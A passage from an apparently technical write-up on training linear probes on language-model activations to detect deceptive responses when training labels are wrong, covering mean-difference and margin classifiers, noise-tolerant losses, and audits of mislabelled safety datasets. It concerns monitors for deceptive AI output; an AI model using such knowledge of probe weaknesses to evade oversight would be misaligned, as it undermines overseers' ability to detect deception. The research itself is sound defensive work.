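w = average of yᵢ·xᵢ.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced this method to work on language-model activations under the name "mass-mean probe". A correctly labelled example contributes +μ to the average and a flipped one contributes −μ, so together they give (1 − 2η)·μ. Some noise also remains after averaging, as a random vector with variance 1/n in each entry and a squared length of about d/n, where d is the number of features. Here d/n is 40, while the squared length of μ is 9.

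For a new response of class t, t·(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. It has mean w·μ ≈ (1 − 2η)·|μ|² and standard deviation |w|. Writing Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and dividing top and bottom by 1 − 2η, gives

accuracy = Φ( |μ|² / √(|μ|² + d/(n(1 − 2η)²)) ).

The number of examples n and the error rate η appear only in the combination n(1 − 2η)². Random label flips therefore have the same effect as reducing a clean training set to n(1 − 2η)² examples. The last column gives accuracies for the hard margin, which is discussed next.

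| Share of labels flipped | Equivalent clean examples | Mean-difference | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 64 | 86% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 36 | 79% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 71% | 68% |

Ten flipped labels among 100 reduce accuracy as much as losing 36 examples. If the researcher could identify and delete those ten, the remaining 90 clean examples would give 89% accuracy. A flipped example is worse than a missing one because it also cancels a good one. When the flip rate η is low, each flip is equivalent to losing nearly four examples, since (1 − 2η)² is close to 1 − 4η. More data can make up the loss as long as η is below one half. At 20% flips, 278 labels give the same accuracy as 100 clean ones.

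The formula treats w·μ as fixed at its average. With 10% flips, that average is 7.2 and w·μ varies by about 0.3 from one training set to another, so this approximation adds little error. The formula also assumes that the flips are independent of z, which matters more. If the wrong labels were concentrated on one kind of response, their noise would not average out.

### What the hard margin adds to the damage

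The hard margin forces every training response to a score of 1 on the side of its label. A response can get there in two ways. Part of the score comes from the direction μ, which all responses share, and the rest comes from the response's own noise vector z, which is almost perpendicular to everyone else's. If the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to each other and to μ, the shared part is

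r = (1 − 2η)·n|μ|² / (d + n|μ|²)

for a correctly labelled response and −r for a flipped one. At 10% flips r is 0.147. A correctly labelled response therefore needs only 0.853 from its own noise, while a flipped one needs 1.147, because it has to overcome the shared part as well. The weights are in the same proportion, so a flipped response gets 1.34 times the weight of a clean one. The ten flipped responses hold 13% of the total weight instead of 10%. Accuracy falls from the 86% of the mean-difference classifier to 84%.

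With clean labels, all the weights are equal and the two classifiers are the same. The hard-margin classifier does worse only because it gives mislabelled examples extra weight.

Lowering C removes that effort. As C falls, the flipped responses reach the cap first, when C is about 0.00029. By about 0.00021 every response is at the cap, all the weights are equal, and w is the mean-difference direction. Lowering C further shrinks w without moving the boundary. In this model the soft margin therefore has two settings separated by a narrow range of C, and the choice between them changes accuracy by two or three points. A grid of C values in powers of ten would skip that range.

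Even the mean-difference classifier fits every wrong label in its training set. If w is multiplied by n, a flipped response's own vector adds about 4,000 to its score toward the recorded label, and the shared direction subtracts only about 730. A small C therefore keeps the probe from giving wrong labels extra weight, but not from fitting them.

Treating the noise vectors as perpendicular is an approximation. The overlap between any two is small, but each response overlaps with 99 others, and together these overlaps shift its weight by about 16% either way. The ratio of 1.34 is therefore an average, and some flipped responses will have less weight than some clean ones. Allowing for the overlaps changes the hard margin's accuracy by less than half a point. Leaving out b is harmless here because the classes are balanced and flips are equally common in both.

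### When fitting wrong labels is harmless

Benign overfitting occurs when a classifier fits all its training labels, including wrong ones, and its error on new data still approaches the lowest possible. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) studies the hard-margin classifier without b on a more general version of the model above. The noise can have different variances in different directions and heavier tails than the normal distribution, and some examples can be much longer than others. The analysis requires the noise vectors to be nearly perpendicular to each other and to μ.

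Their results also apply to probes trained without an explicit margin objective. On separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss with no penalty on w gradually turns w towards the hard-margin direction, so a probe trained this way for long enough ends up close to that direction.

When the noise has the same variance in every direction, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the error caused by an imperfect w shrinks to zero if the following quantity does:

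(η·n/d + 1/|μ|² + d/(n·|μ|⁴)) / (1 − 2η)².

Apart from a factor of (1 − 2η)² on one of them, the last two terms add up to the inverse square of the number inside Φ in the mean-difference formula. The new term, η·n/d, comes from fitting the flipped labels, and a larger |μ| does not reduce it. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this is because, as the classes move apart, the flipped examples together come to hold half of the total weight, however few they are. With 10% flips, each wrong label then has nine times the weight of a right one. The term is still small if there are many more features than examples. In the worked example it is 0.0025, against 0.11 and 0.49 for the other two.

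A boundary bent around wrong labels can still classify most points correctly. In the worked example, each class is a thin shell of radius 63 around its centre, and the hard-margin boundary passes only about 1 unit from that centre. Even so, 84% of the points are on the correct side, because in 4,000 dimensions they have a standard deviation of only 1 along any single direction, including the one perpendicular to the boundary. A drawing on paper would misleadingly show the boundary cutting the shell almost in half.

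For normal noise, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if d grows faster than n², overfitting is benign when |μ| grows faster than (d/n)^(1/4) and not benign otherwise. With a hundred examples, that calls for well over 10,000 features, more than a typical probe has. In the worked example, (d/n)^(1/4) is 2.5, so |μ| = 3 is barely above it. The theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the accuracy for a case like this one. The direct calculation shows that most of the loss comes from the small sample. The best achievable accuracy is 99.9%, training on a hundred clean labels reaches 90%, and the ten flipped labels and the hard margin together take off another six points.

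Karhadkar and colleagues analysed small two-layer networks trained on the hinge loss, a family that includes linear classifiers as a special case. Their results require the number of features, d, to grow only in proportion to the number of examples, n. The outcome depends on the share of each example's squared length that comes from the signal. If the share is at least some constant divided by the number of flipped labels, the overfitting is benign. If it is at most some constant divided by d, the error on new data is at least 1/8. In the worked example the share is 9/4,009, or about 1/445. This is well between 1/10 (one over the number of flipped labels) and 1/4,000 (one over d), so neither result clearly covers it.

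Most probes include a constant b, which this theory usually leaves out. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, added it by giving every example an extra feature that is always 1. This makes the examples slightly less perpendicular, so the proof needs more total noise variance to dilute the effect. When the noise is equal in all directions, this requirement is weaker than the existing ones. With label noise, the requirement has the flip rate η in the denominator, so it grows as flips get rarer, although Kondo interprets it as meaning that more noise calls for more dimensions. The clean case has no such factor, and it looks like a by-product of the proof, which Kondo says the extra factors may be.

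Unequal variances matter more in practice, since network activations often vary far more in a few directions than in all the others. Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, study this case for a classifier that fits the labels by least squares, with an optional penalty on w. When all examples are support vectors, as in the worked example, the unpenalised version is the same as the hard-margin classifier. Tsigler and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign when the share of flipped labels is below a small constant, |μ| is large enough, there are few high-variance directions compared with n, and the remaining directions are numerous and similar enough that none dominates. The classifier can then use those many small directions to fit the wrong labels with little effect on new responses, because a new response has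 almost no component along the combination of directions used to fit them.

The threshold for C is higher when the examples share a few large directions, because only the small directions are available for fitting individual labels. α is then closer to one divided by the squared length in the small directions alone. If 90% of |x|² = 4,000 lies in the large directions, C starts to limit α at about 0.0025 instead of 0.00025, which is still far below the default.

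Tsigler and colleagues also asked whether a stronger penalty improves accuracy. With clean labels and enough small directions, they found it cannot help by more than a constant factor and sometimes hurts. With flipped labels, they could bound the performance only from one side, so their theory does not settle whether a stronger penalty helps. In the worked example it does, raising accuracy from 84% to 86%.

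### Flipping labels in real probing data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, deliberately flipped labels in probing tasks. They assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on subjects from spam and news headlines to grammar and medical texts. For each text, they took the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the text's last word or word fragment, and they trained probes on up to 1,024 examples. They flipped a random share of the training labels, in eleven steps from none to one half, and left the test labels unchanged.

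The researchers compared two kinds of probe. One was ordinary logistic regression on the activations, with C chosen from ten values between 0.00001 and 100,000. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The researchers kept the 128 features, out of about 16,000, whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those.

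At every level of label noise, the sparse-autoencoder probe showed no meaningful improvement on average over plain logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues got the same result on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. There was good reason to expect the sparse-autoencoder probe to cope better with wrong labels. With 128 features and 1,024 examples, a probe can no longer fit every label, and in the mean-difference formula a smaller d/n raises accuracy, provided that the 128 features keep the signal. Random flips should not spoil the selection of features much either, because they shrink the difference between the class averages by the same factor, 1 − 2η, for every feature.

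The likely explanation is that the selected features lost some of the signal. The sparse probes were already slightly behind on clean, plentiful data, where wrong labels could not have caused the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression with four other standard methods on the full activations, one of which also reduced the number of features, and logistic regression most often had the highest AUC. The formula would also predict only moderate harm from moderate noise with 1,024 examples. Flipping 20% of the labels leaves the equivalent of 369 clean examples, though flipping 40% leaves only 41.

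The researchers had to choose the two probes in advance because the data they would have used to select the best probe also had flipped labels. Even before they flipped any, at least one dataset, a collection of sentences labelled for grammar, had many wrong labels.

### A handful of positive examples

The same model can describe a dataset with few positives, if one counts the noise in the two class averages separately. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the mean-difference classifier is as accurate as one trained on a balanced set of size

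4 / (1/n₊ + 1/n₋).

Five positives and five negatives count as 10 examples. Five positives and 1,750 negatives count as 19.9, and more negatives can never raise that above 20. Adding negatives to a balanced training set can therefore at most double its effective size. With |μ| = 3, 4,000 features and five positives, going from 5 to 1,750 negatives raises the AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. With 100 positives, going from 100 to 1,750 negatives raises it only from 0.991 to 0.998.

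This fits Tyagi and Heimersheim's results, in which extra negatives raised AUC by about 0.05 with up to ten positives and by almost nothing with 50 or more. The match in size is partly luck, because the model's value of |μ| is arbitrary, but for any |μ| the formula predicts that the gain will shrink as positives are added.

When positives were scarcest, the extra negatives raised recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is closer to how people would use such a probe, by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on honesty. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained the spam probes on emails and also tested them on text messages, where the extra negatives helped less. With up to ten positives, they raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031, and with 50 to 150 positives they lowered both. All the added negatives were emails, which may have tied the probe more closely to what ordinary email looks like.

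Tyagi and Heimersheim set C to 1 for the linear probes in their main results without tuning it. They argue that someone with three verified cases of misbehaviour cannot spare any for choosing settings. By the reasoning above, that default probably puts the probes close to the hard margin, where they fit every positive label they are given.

Among spam probes trained on models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, those on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though the trend was not perfectly regular. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so d is larger. When noise dominates, accuracy depends on n·|μ|⁴/d, so a larger d by itself makes the direction harder to find. The gap between spam and ordinary mail must therefore have grown fast enough in the larger models to outweigh the extra features.

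None of these experiments flipped the labels of any of the scarce positives, but the formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If one of the five positives is really an honest response, the average of the positives moves from μ to 0.6μ, and the effective sample shrinks to 0.8² = 0.64 of its size. With 1,750 clean negatives, the AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.76, which cancels about two-thirds of the gain from the extra 1,745 negatives. If instead 1% of the negatives (about 17 or 18) are really deceptive, the effective sample shrinks by only 2%. A researcher with limited time for checking labels should therefore check the positives first.

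## Do other losses cope better than the hinge loss?

Distant errors do damage because the hinge loss has no upper limit, so an obvious remedy is a bounded loss. But random label flips can also cause the hinge loss and most similar losses to fail, even with unlimited training data.

### How random flips defeat convex losses

The hinge, logistic and squared losses are all convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the graph. This makes training easy because any local minimum of the total loss is also a global minimum, so a program that keeps moving downhill reaches the best solution.

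Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting, which adds up the weighted votes of many simple classifiers. Their theorem also applies to linear detectors, because a boosted classifier is linear in those votes. It covers every convex loss that has a continuous slope, never rises as y·s rises, is still falling at y·s = 0, and tends to zero as y·s grows. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, they constructed four training examples that a linear classifier can separate when the labels are clean. A classifier trained with that loss on randomly flipped labels misclassifies two of the four. The proof includes each example with both labels in the exact proportions that the flip rate implies, so more data would not help.

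The logistic loss meets these conditions. The hinge loss doesn't, because it has a corner, but the same construction also makes it fail. The construction uses four positive examples and a classifier without a constant b. One example is easy, at (1, 0). Two are at (0.02, −0.02) and one is at (0.02, 0.1). The weights w = (50, 0) classify all four correctly, with scores of 50, 1, 1 and 1.

Now flip 10% of the labels. At a score s, each example costs on average

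0.9·max(0, 1 − s) + 0.1·max(0, 1 + s),

which is lowest at s = 1, where it is 0.2. The easy example scores 50 and costs 5.1, all of it from its flipped copies, and the total is 5.7. The weights w = (1, 9.8) bring the easy example down to a score of 1. They also give the example at (0.02, 0.1) a score of 1, but they give the two examples at (0.02, −0.02) a score of −0.176, which is wrong. Those two cost 1.14 each, and the total is only 2.68. Any weights that get all four right cost more than 3.1. Training therefore accepts two cheap mistakes to avoid one expensive penalty on an example that it was classifying correctly.

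### What this means for a soft margin

The calculation above has no penalty on w. With the penalty ½|w|², the answer depends on C. Suppose there are 200 training examples in the same proportions (50, 100 and 50), with a tenth of the labels in each group flipped. For C between about 0.02 and 4, training gives w = (1, 2.4C). The hundred examples at (0.02, −0.02) are on the right side only while 2.4C is below 1, so the detector classifies every example correctly up to C = 0.42. Above that, including at the common default of C = 1, it gets half of them wrong.

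Tuning C on held-out data would fix this case, even if the held-out labels had the same flip rate. A correct detector would agree with 90% of those labels and a detector that is wrong on half the examples would agree with 50%, so the smaller C would score higher.

Long and Servedio proved that two other ways of restraining the weights, stopping training early and limiting the sum of the absolute weights, can fail. Their counterexample for the limit has just two kinds of positive example, at (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ), with slightly more of the first. When γ is small, the loss is nearly a straight line over the range of scores that the limit allows, so training puts all the weight on whichever feature lowers the loss faster and misclassifies every example of the second kind. With a strong penalty on |w|², training would divide the weight between the two features and get both kinds right.

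The failure also depends on leaving out the constant b. With b included, the four-example problem is trivial, since a large b makes every score positive. The failure returns if the training set also contains a mirror image of each example, at −x with a negative label, because the best b is then zero.

The theorem shows that bad datasets exist, but not that they are common. Long and Servedio found the same weakness in a less artificial setting, with 21 yes-or-no features, 4,000 examples and 10% of labels flipped. Three boosting methods had average training errors of 27% to 33%, although an equal vote of the 21 features classifies every clean example correctly. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the restriction to linear separators, not to the losses or the algorithms. With a flexible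 enough classifier, the flipped copies of one example no longer affect the scores of the others, but such a classifier needs more data.

A probe with 4,000 features trained on a hundred responses is also linear, but it can fit each wrong label separately, so training involves no trade-off between low-loss and high-loss errors. Its main problem is having too few examples, which a different loss cannot fix.

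### Losses with a ceiling

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, give a condition under which random flips do no harm. Write ℓ(y, s) for the loss at score s under label y. The condition is that the losses under the two labels always add up to the same constant K:

ℓ(+1, s) + ℓ(−1, s) = K for every score s.

If a share η of the labels is flipped at random, the average loss on an example with true label y is

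(1 − η)·ℓ(y, s) + η·(K − ℓ(y, s)) = (1 − 2η)·ℓ(y, s) + η·K.

This is the clean loss, shrunk by a fixed factor and shifted by a constant, so the same classifier minimises both. The result requires η to be below one half, but it doesn't require knowing the value of η.

The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^s) for a positive label, meets the condition with K = 1, as does a simple count of errors. A hinge loss with a ceiling of 2, one form of the ramp loss, meets it with K = 2. Under this ceiling, the flipped copies of the easy example above have a loss of 2 each instead of 51. The correct weights (50, 0) then have a total loss of 0.8, compared with 2.68 for (1, 9.8). The same ceiling would have kept the boundary at 0 in the one-dimensional example with a mislabelled response at −25.

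The height of the cap matters. Many papers cap the hinge loss at 1, which breaks the condition because the losses for the two labels add up to 2 at a score of 0 but to 1 at a score of 3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a hinge capped at 1 still tolerates random flips when some boundary separates the clean classes perfectly and there is no penalty on w. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this loss when the classes overlap.

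A bounded loss can also fail on mislabelled data. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) tested the TangentBoost loss, (2·arctan(y·s) − 1)², which never exceeds about 17. They searched a fine grid of weights on Long and Servedio's four examples, with labels flipped at a 30% rate, and found that the weights with the lowest loss misclassified half the examples.

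Ghosh and colleagues extend the guarantee to flip rates that vary from example to example, provided that the clean classes are separable and a steepness parameter in the loss is large enough. In their argument, each example has a weight of 1 minus twice its flip rate. If more than half the labels for one kind of response are wrong, that weight is negative, and training favours the wrong answer for those responses.

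The main cost of a ceiling is computational. A bounded loss that is not constant cannot be convex, so training can stop at a local minimum that is far from the best solution. Xu, Crammer and Schuurmans (2006), in *Robust Support Vector Machine Training via Convex Outlier Ablation*, show how this happens. They give each example a number k between 0 and 1 that states how far training should count it, and they set its loss to

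k·hinge + (1 − k).

With w fixed, the best k is 1 when the hinge loss is below 1 and 0 when it is above, which gives exactly a hinge loss capped at 1. With every k fixed, the problem is an ordinary soft-margin SVM. Alternating between optimising k and w immediately gets stuck, because it discards the points that the current boundary misclassifies, leaving none that would move the boundary.

Xu and colleagues instead replaced the products of pairs of k's with a matrix of free variables, which makes the problem convex but only approximates the original. The matrix has one entry for every pair of examples, which in 2006 limited training to a few hundred examples. That would still be enough for a probe trained on a hundred responses.

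The researchers tested the method on telling apart pairs of speech sounds, with 100 training examples, 902 features and 5,000 test examples for each pair. It was significantly more accurate than a soft margin on six of ten pairs, and the other four differences were not significant. They chose the penalty on w by cross-validating the soft margin and reused it for the new method, so the comparison did not favour the new method. They flipped no labels but picked sounds that naturally produce many outliers, so the gains probably reflect protection against odd recordings more than against wrong labels.

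For the probe with 4,000 features from the previous section, a ceiling on the loss would make no difference at the default C = 1. Leaving one wrong label unfitted would reduce ½|w|² by less than 0.0002 but add at least 1 to the loss, so training would fit the wrong label anyway.

### The unhinged loss

Van Rooyen and colleagues looked for a convex loss that meets the constant-sum condition. If two convex functions add up to a constant, both must be straight lines. Apart from its scale and an added constant, the only convex candidate is therefore

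ℓ(y, s) = 1 − y·s.

The hinge loss without its flat part is called the unhinged loss. It decreases without bound as a correct score grows, so training needs a penalty or limit on w to have a solution.

With a penalty (λ/2)·|w|² and the losses averaged, the solution w is 1/λ times the average of yᵢ·xᵢ. For balanced classes this is the mean-difference classifier. Changing λ rescales the scores but doesn't move the boundary, so there is no setting to tune. As the previous section showed, random label flips shorten w but don't change its direction, apart from sampling noise.

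The hinge loss gives the same classifier when the penalty is strong enough. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove this for λ ≥ R², where R is the length of the longest example. A penalty that strong keeps every score between −1 and 1, where the hinge loss is a straight line. In terms of C, the condition is C ≤ 1/(n·R²). For a hundred activation vectors, that means C ≤ 0.01 if they are scaled to length 1 and C ≤ 0.0000025 if they are unscaled with |x|² = 4,000. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, since C = 0.00021 was already small enough in the previous section's model, where the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The logistic loss approaches the same classifier as its penalty grows.

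A soft margin with a small C therefore already has the tolerance that the theorem seemed to rule out, but it also has the weaknesses of a mean-difference classifier. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives another small dataset that shows this. A quarter of the examples are at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), all labelled positive. The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly. For γ = 0.05, the unhinged loss gives weights proportional to (0.29, 0.20), and the examples at (0.05, −0.10) get a negative score, so half the data are misclassified even though every label is correct. The unhinged loss is guaranteed only to do no worse with randomly flipped labels than with clean ones, and here it does no better than guessing with clean labels.

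The unhinged loss also does not protect against outliers. It gives every example the same weight, so an example's influence is proportional to the length of its feature vector. With the mislabelled response at −25 in the one-dimensional example, the sum of yᵢ·xᵢ is 10 + 10 − 25 = −5, so the detector ranks the other twenty responses the wrong way round.

Van Rooyen and colleagues compared the losses on 800 examples from Long and Servedio's construction, over 125 trials. The hinge loss had an average error of 15% with 10% of labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped, while the unhinged loss had no error in either case. But the researchers set λ to 10⁻¹⁶, so the hinge loss had almost no penalty on w, and by their own theorem a strong penalty would have made the two classifiers identical. On one real dataset with clean labels, the unhinged loss had an error of 19%, against 5% for the hinge loss.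 The hinge loss was still ahead at 10% flips, with an error of 15%, and fell behind only at 20% flips, when its error reached 21%.

### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If the flip rate is known, it is possible to undo its average effect on any loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe the method, which Nagarajan Natarajan and others published in 2013. For an assumed flip rate a, it replaces ℓ by

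[(1 − a)·ℓ(y, s) − a·ℓ(−y, s)] / (1 − 2a).

A deceptive response with a score of 2 has a clean hinge loss of 0, and its loss under the wrong label would be 3. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is (0.8·0 − 0.2·3)/0.6 = −1 if the recorded label is "deceptive" and (0.8·3 − 0.2·0)/0.6 = 4 if it is "honest". The first case occurs 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the corrected loss averages −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, which is the clean loss.

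When the two classes have different error rates, the same idea works with 1 − η₊ − η₋ in the denominator. This is another reason η₊ + η₋ must stay below 1.

What if the assumed rate is wrong? With a true rate η and an assumed rate a, the average corrected loss is

[(1 − η − a)·ℓ(y, s) + (η − a)·ℓ(−y, s)] / (1 − 2a).

Underestimating the noise rate is safer than overestimating it. If the true rate is 20% and the researcher assumes 10%, the true label gets a weight of 0.875 and the wrong one 0.125, so training proceeds as if 12.5% of the labels were flipped instead of 20%. If the researcher assumes 30%, the weights are 1.25 and −0.25. Because of the negative weight, the average loss keeps falling as correct scores grow, from −0.75 at a score of 2 to −2.75 at a score of 10, and only the penalty on w limits their size.

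The rate is hard to estimate from a small set. If a researcher rechecks 20 labels and finds two errors, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

The correction has another weakness when features outnumber examples. It works by averaging over many similar examples, some labelled correctly and some not, but a hundred responses in 4,000 dimensions have no such near-duplicates. With a = 0.2, an example that scores s > 1 on the side of its recorded label has a corrected loss of −(1 + s)/3, which falls without limit as s grows. A probe that can fit every label can therefore keep lowering its loss by increasing s on every example, including the mislabelled ones.

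### The breakdown point

A loss that tolerates random label flips may still fail on a few badly placed examples. Statisticians measure robustness to such examples with the breakdown point, the largest share of the training data that someone can replace with arbitrary examples while the result still carries information about the rest. A linear soft margin has a breakdown point of zero, because a single response far enough away can ruin it, as in the one-dimensional example.

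Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, analyse a method that may ignore the share μ of training examples on which the classifier does worst. A second setting, ν, replaces C, and at least a share ν − μ of the examples become support vectors. They prove that the breakdown point is exactly μ if ν and μ satisfy simple inequalities, and less than μ otherwise.

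A counting argument shows where the limit on ν comes from. In the dual problem, the weights in each class must add up to 1, and no single example may have more than 2/((ν − μ)·m), where m is the number of examples. Each class therefore needs at least (ν − μ)·m/2 usable examples, or training has no finite solution. Let r be the smaller class's share of the data. In the worst case an adversary replaces μ·m examples of that class, and the method then ignores another μ·m good ones. This leaves (r − 2μ)·m, so the requirement is

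ν − μ ≤ 2·(r − 2μ).

With fifty honest and fifty deceptive responses, r is 0.5. The method can tolerate ten bad examples (μ = 0.1) with any ν above 0.1 and up to 0.7, but it can tolerate twenty only with ν between 0.2 and 0.4. No setting tolerates twenty-five. If only five of 1,755 examples are positive, the method can tolerate at most two bad examples, however many negatives there are. The inequality also shortens the search for good settings, because the search can skip every pair that violates it.

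Surviving in this sense means that bad examples cannot move the boundary arbitrarily far, but ten well-chosen wrong labels near it can still make the detector less accurate.

### What recent experiments show

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss*, propose a loss that at first rises a little faster than the hinge, then levels off and stays at 1 for every example on the wrong side of the boundary. Their solver, which finds a local solution, took 0.03 seconds on 30,000 artificial examples, while an older method of training with a ramp loss took 2,886 seconds.

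To test the effect of label noise, they flipped up to 10% of the labels in each class of two small datasets, one of breast cancer cases (683 examples, 9 features) and one called "australian" (690 examples, 14 features). They tuned every method over the same grid of settings and measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Labels flipped | Breast cancer, hinge | Breast cancer, hybrid | Australian, hinge | Australian, hybrid |
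|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.92 | 97.22 | 85.51 | 86.09 |
| 4% | 92.98 | 93.71 | 83.33 | 83.91 |
| 10% | 87.26 | 88.29 | 78.55 | 78.84 |

With 10% of labels flipped, the new loss gained 1.03 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset and 0.29 on the other, which is seven more correct answers out of 683 and two more out of 690. Even with clean labels, the standard deviation of accuracy between folds was 1 to 3 points on the two datasets. The ramp loss did no better than the hinge loss on the Australian data at any flip rate.

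Accuracy probably dropped so much in every column because the test labels were flipped too. Random flips at this rate in the training labels alone should hardly hurt a classifier with 9 features and several hundred examples. A detector that is right 96.92% of the time would agree with 87.5% of test labels if a tenth of them were wrong, and the hinge loss scored 87.26%. For the Australian data, the same calculation gives 78.4%, and the hinge loss scored 78.55%. If so, 10% flips barely reduced the tuned hinge loss's true accuracy, and a better loss could have recovered little.

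*Robust Support Vector Machines for Imbalanced and Noisy Data* (Mohasel and Koosha, 2025) reports much larger gains. Its method counts margin violations instead of measuring their size. It starts from a subset of the data that a boundary can separate and adds the remaining examples one at a time, using a technique from operations research called Benders decomposition. The paper compares this method with a soft margin on nine datasets of 15 to 250 examples. The noise in these datasets was overlap between classes, and the experiments did not involve flipping any labels.

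The two biggest gains were on the "cloud" dataset (108 examples), where accuracy rose from 32% to 68%, and on a leukemia dataset (72 examples, 7,129 features), where it rose from 33% to 67%. The precision and recall figures show that on both datasets each method predicted a single class for every test example, and the new method's happened to be the more common one. The soft margin also predicted only one class on three other datasets. On leukemia, the reason is probably the Gaussian kernel. If the features are standardised, the squared distance between two unrelated examples is about 14,000. With the smallest γ tried, 0.001, the kernel between them is then about e⁻¹⁴, or practically zero, so every new example gets the score b. On the four datasets where the soft margin predicted more than one class, the new method got one more test example right on three and tied on the fourth.

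Neither study therefore shows a clear advantage over a well-tuned soft margin when up to 10% of labels are wrong. A ceiling on the loss helps most against distant outliers in data with few features, and scaling each example to unit length is a simpler way to remove much of that danger. None of these experiments used language-model activations. For a probe trained on a hundred responses, the calculations above suggest that choosing a small enough C matters more than replacing the hinge loss.

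## How common are wrong labels, and how can they be found and corrected?

A well-chosen C keeps a probe from giving wrong labels extra weight, but it cannot recover the information lost to the errors. In the example with a hundred responses and 4,000 features, flipping ten labels at random leaves the equivalent of 64 clean examples, and correcting those labels would restore the full hundred. Whether that is worth the work depends on how many labels are wrong and how much checking it takes to find them.

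### What audits have found

An audit compares the labels with a second opinion, so the error rate it reports depends on the source of that opinion. The rates are fairly low for popular public datasets. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average of 3.4% wrong labels in ten well-known test sets, including the photo collection ImageNet and a set of Amazon reviews. Training sets may have more, because people usually check them less carefully.

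Audits of safety data have produced higher rates. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model argues that a chatbot's response breaks a written safety policy, another defends the response, and a third gives a verdict. They ran it on samples from public safety benchmarks. When the verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, three people reviewed the case, and the researchers changed the label only if all three agreed with CourtGuard. They changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in their sample of BeaverTails, a set of questions with chatbot answers, and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in their sample of ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations.

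The true rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the labels that matched CourtGuard's, so any mistakes it shared with the original annotators were missed. They could also be lower, because the reviewers judged CourtGuard's reasoning instead of labelling each case from scratch, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The auditors also used a different standard from the original annotators. They applied the policies of OpenAI and of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, while the original annotators had followed each dataset's own rules. ToxicChat's labels partly record whether the user was trying to get harmful content. Some of its conversations have an empty response, which the auditors' standard counts as safe because it cannot help anybody do harm. Each label can be correct under its own standard, and Suleymanov and colleagues say that a changed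 label does not imply that the original benchmark was wrong. BeaverTails' own annotators agreed with each other on only 81.68% of the safety labels.

Some of the changes look like clear corrections. One answer that BeaverTails had labelled unsafe explained that foxglove is a garden plant with medical uses and is toxic in large amounts. Other changes are debatable. In a case from HarmBench, another benchmark, a user asked how to find chop shops (garages that break up stolen cars) in Los Angeles, and the chatbot suggested contacting the police and asking at junkyards. The auditors changed the label from "safe" to "unsafe" because the answer could help someone locate a chop shop.

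In an earlier audit, in 2023, Zhu and others used an automatic tool called Docta to search data meant for training harmless models.

Kantamneni and colleagues found suspicious labels by accident in CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One sparse-autoencoder feature was active on ungrammatical text, but many of the sentences it picked out were labelled "grammatical" despite obvious mistakes. An ordinary logistic regression probe found similar sentences. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 random sentences. They treated the majority verdict as correct, and it differed from 25% of the labels. An earlier validation, published in 2019, combined the judgements of native English speakers and found 13% disagreement.

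If both samples were representative, the language models and the native speakers must have disagreed on at least 12% of sentences, so they cannot both be reliable standards. The lower figure seems safer, because what counts as acceptable English depends on what its speakers accept, and the three models may share a bias toward textbook grammar.

A dataset can also have correct labels but too few of them. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had ten experts label 15,063 prompts and responses with every category of harm that applied, from a list of 15. A majority vote produced 24,034 labels. The usual practice of recording one category per example would miss at least 37% of those. With the usual labels, the training data for a single-category detector, such as one for physical harm, would therefore record many true positives as negatives.

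Errors can also enter after the annotators have finished. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that turned reviewers' feedback on contracts into labels by searching the metadata for a particular string. When the string was missing, the program recorded that the contract broke no rule, even if the reviewer's written comment described a violation. An AI agent correctly reported that one contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge model, which relied on the bad label, counted the report as a false alarm. Reading a few of the original comments next to their labels would have exposed the bug.

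### Check the rare class first

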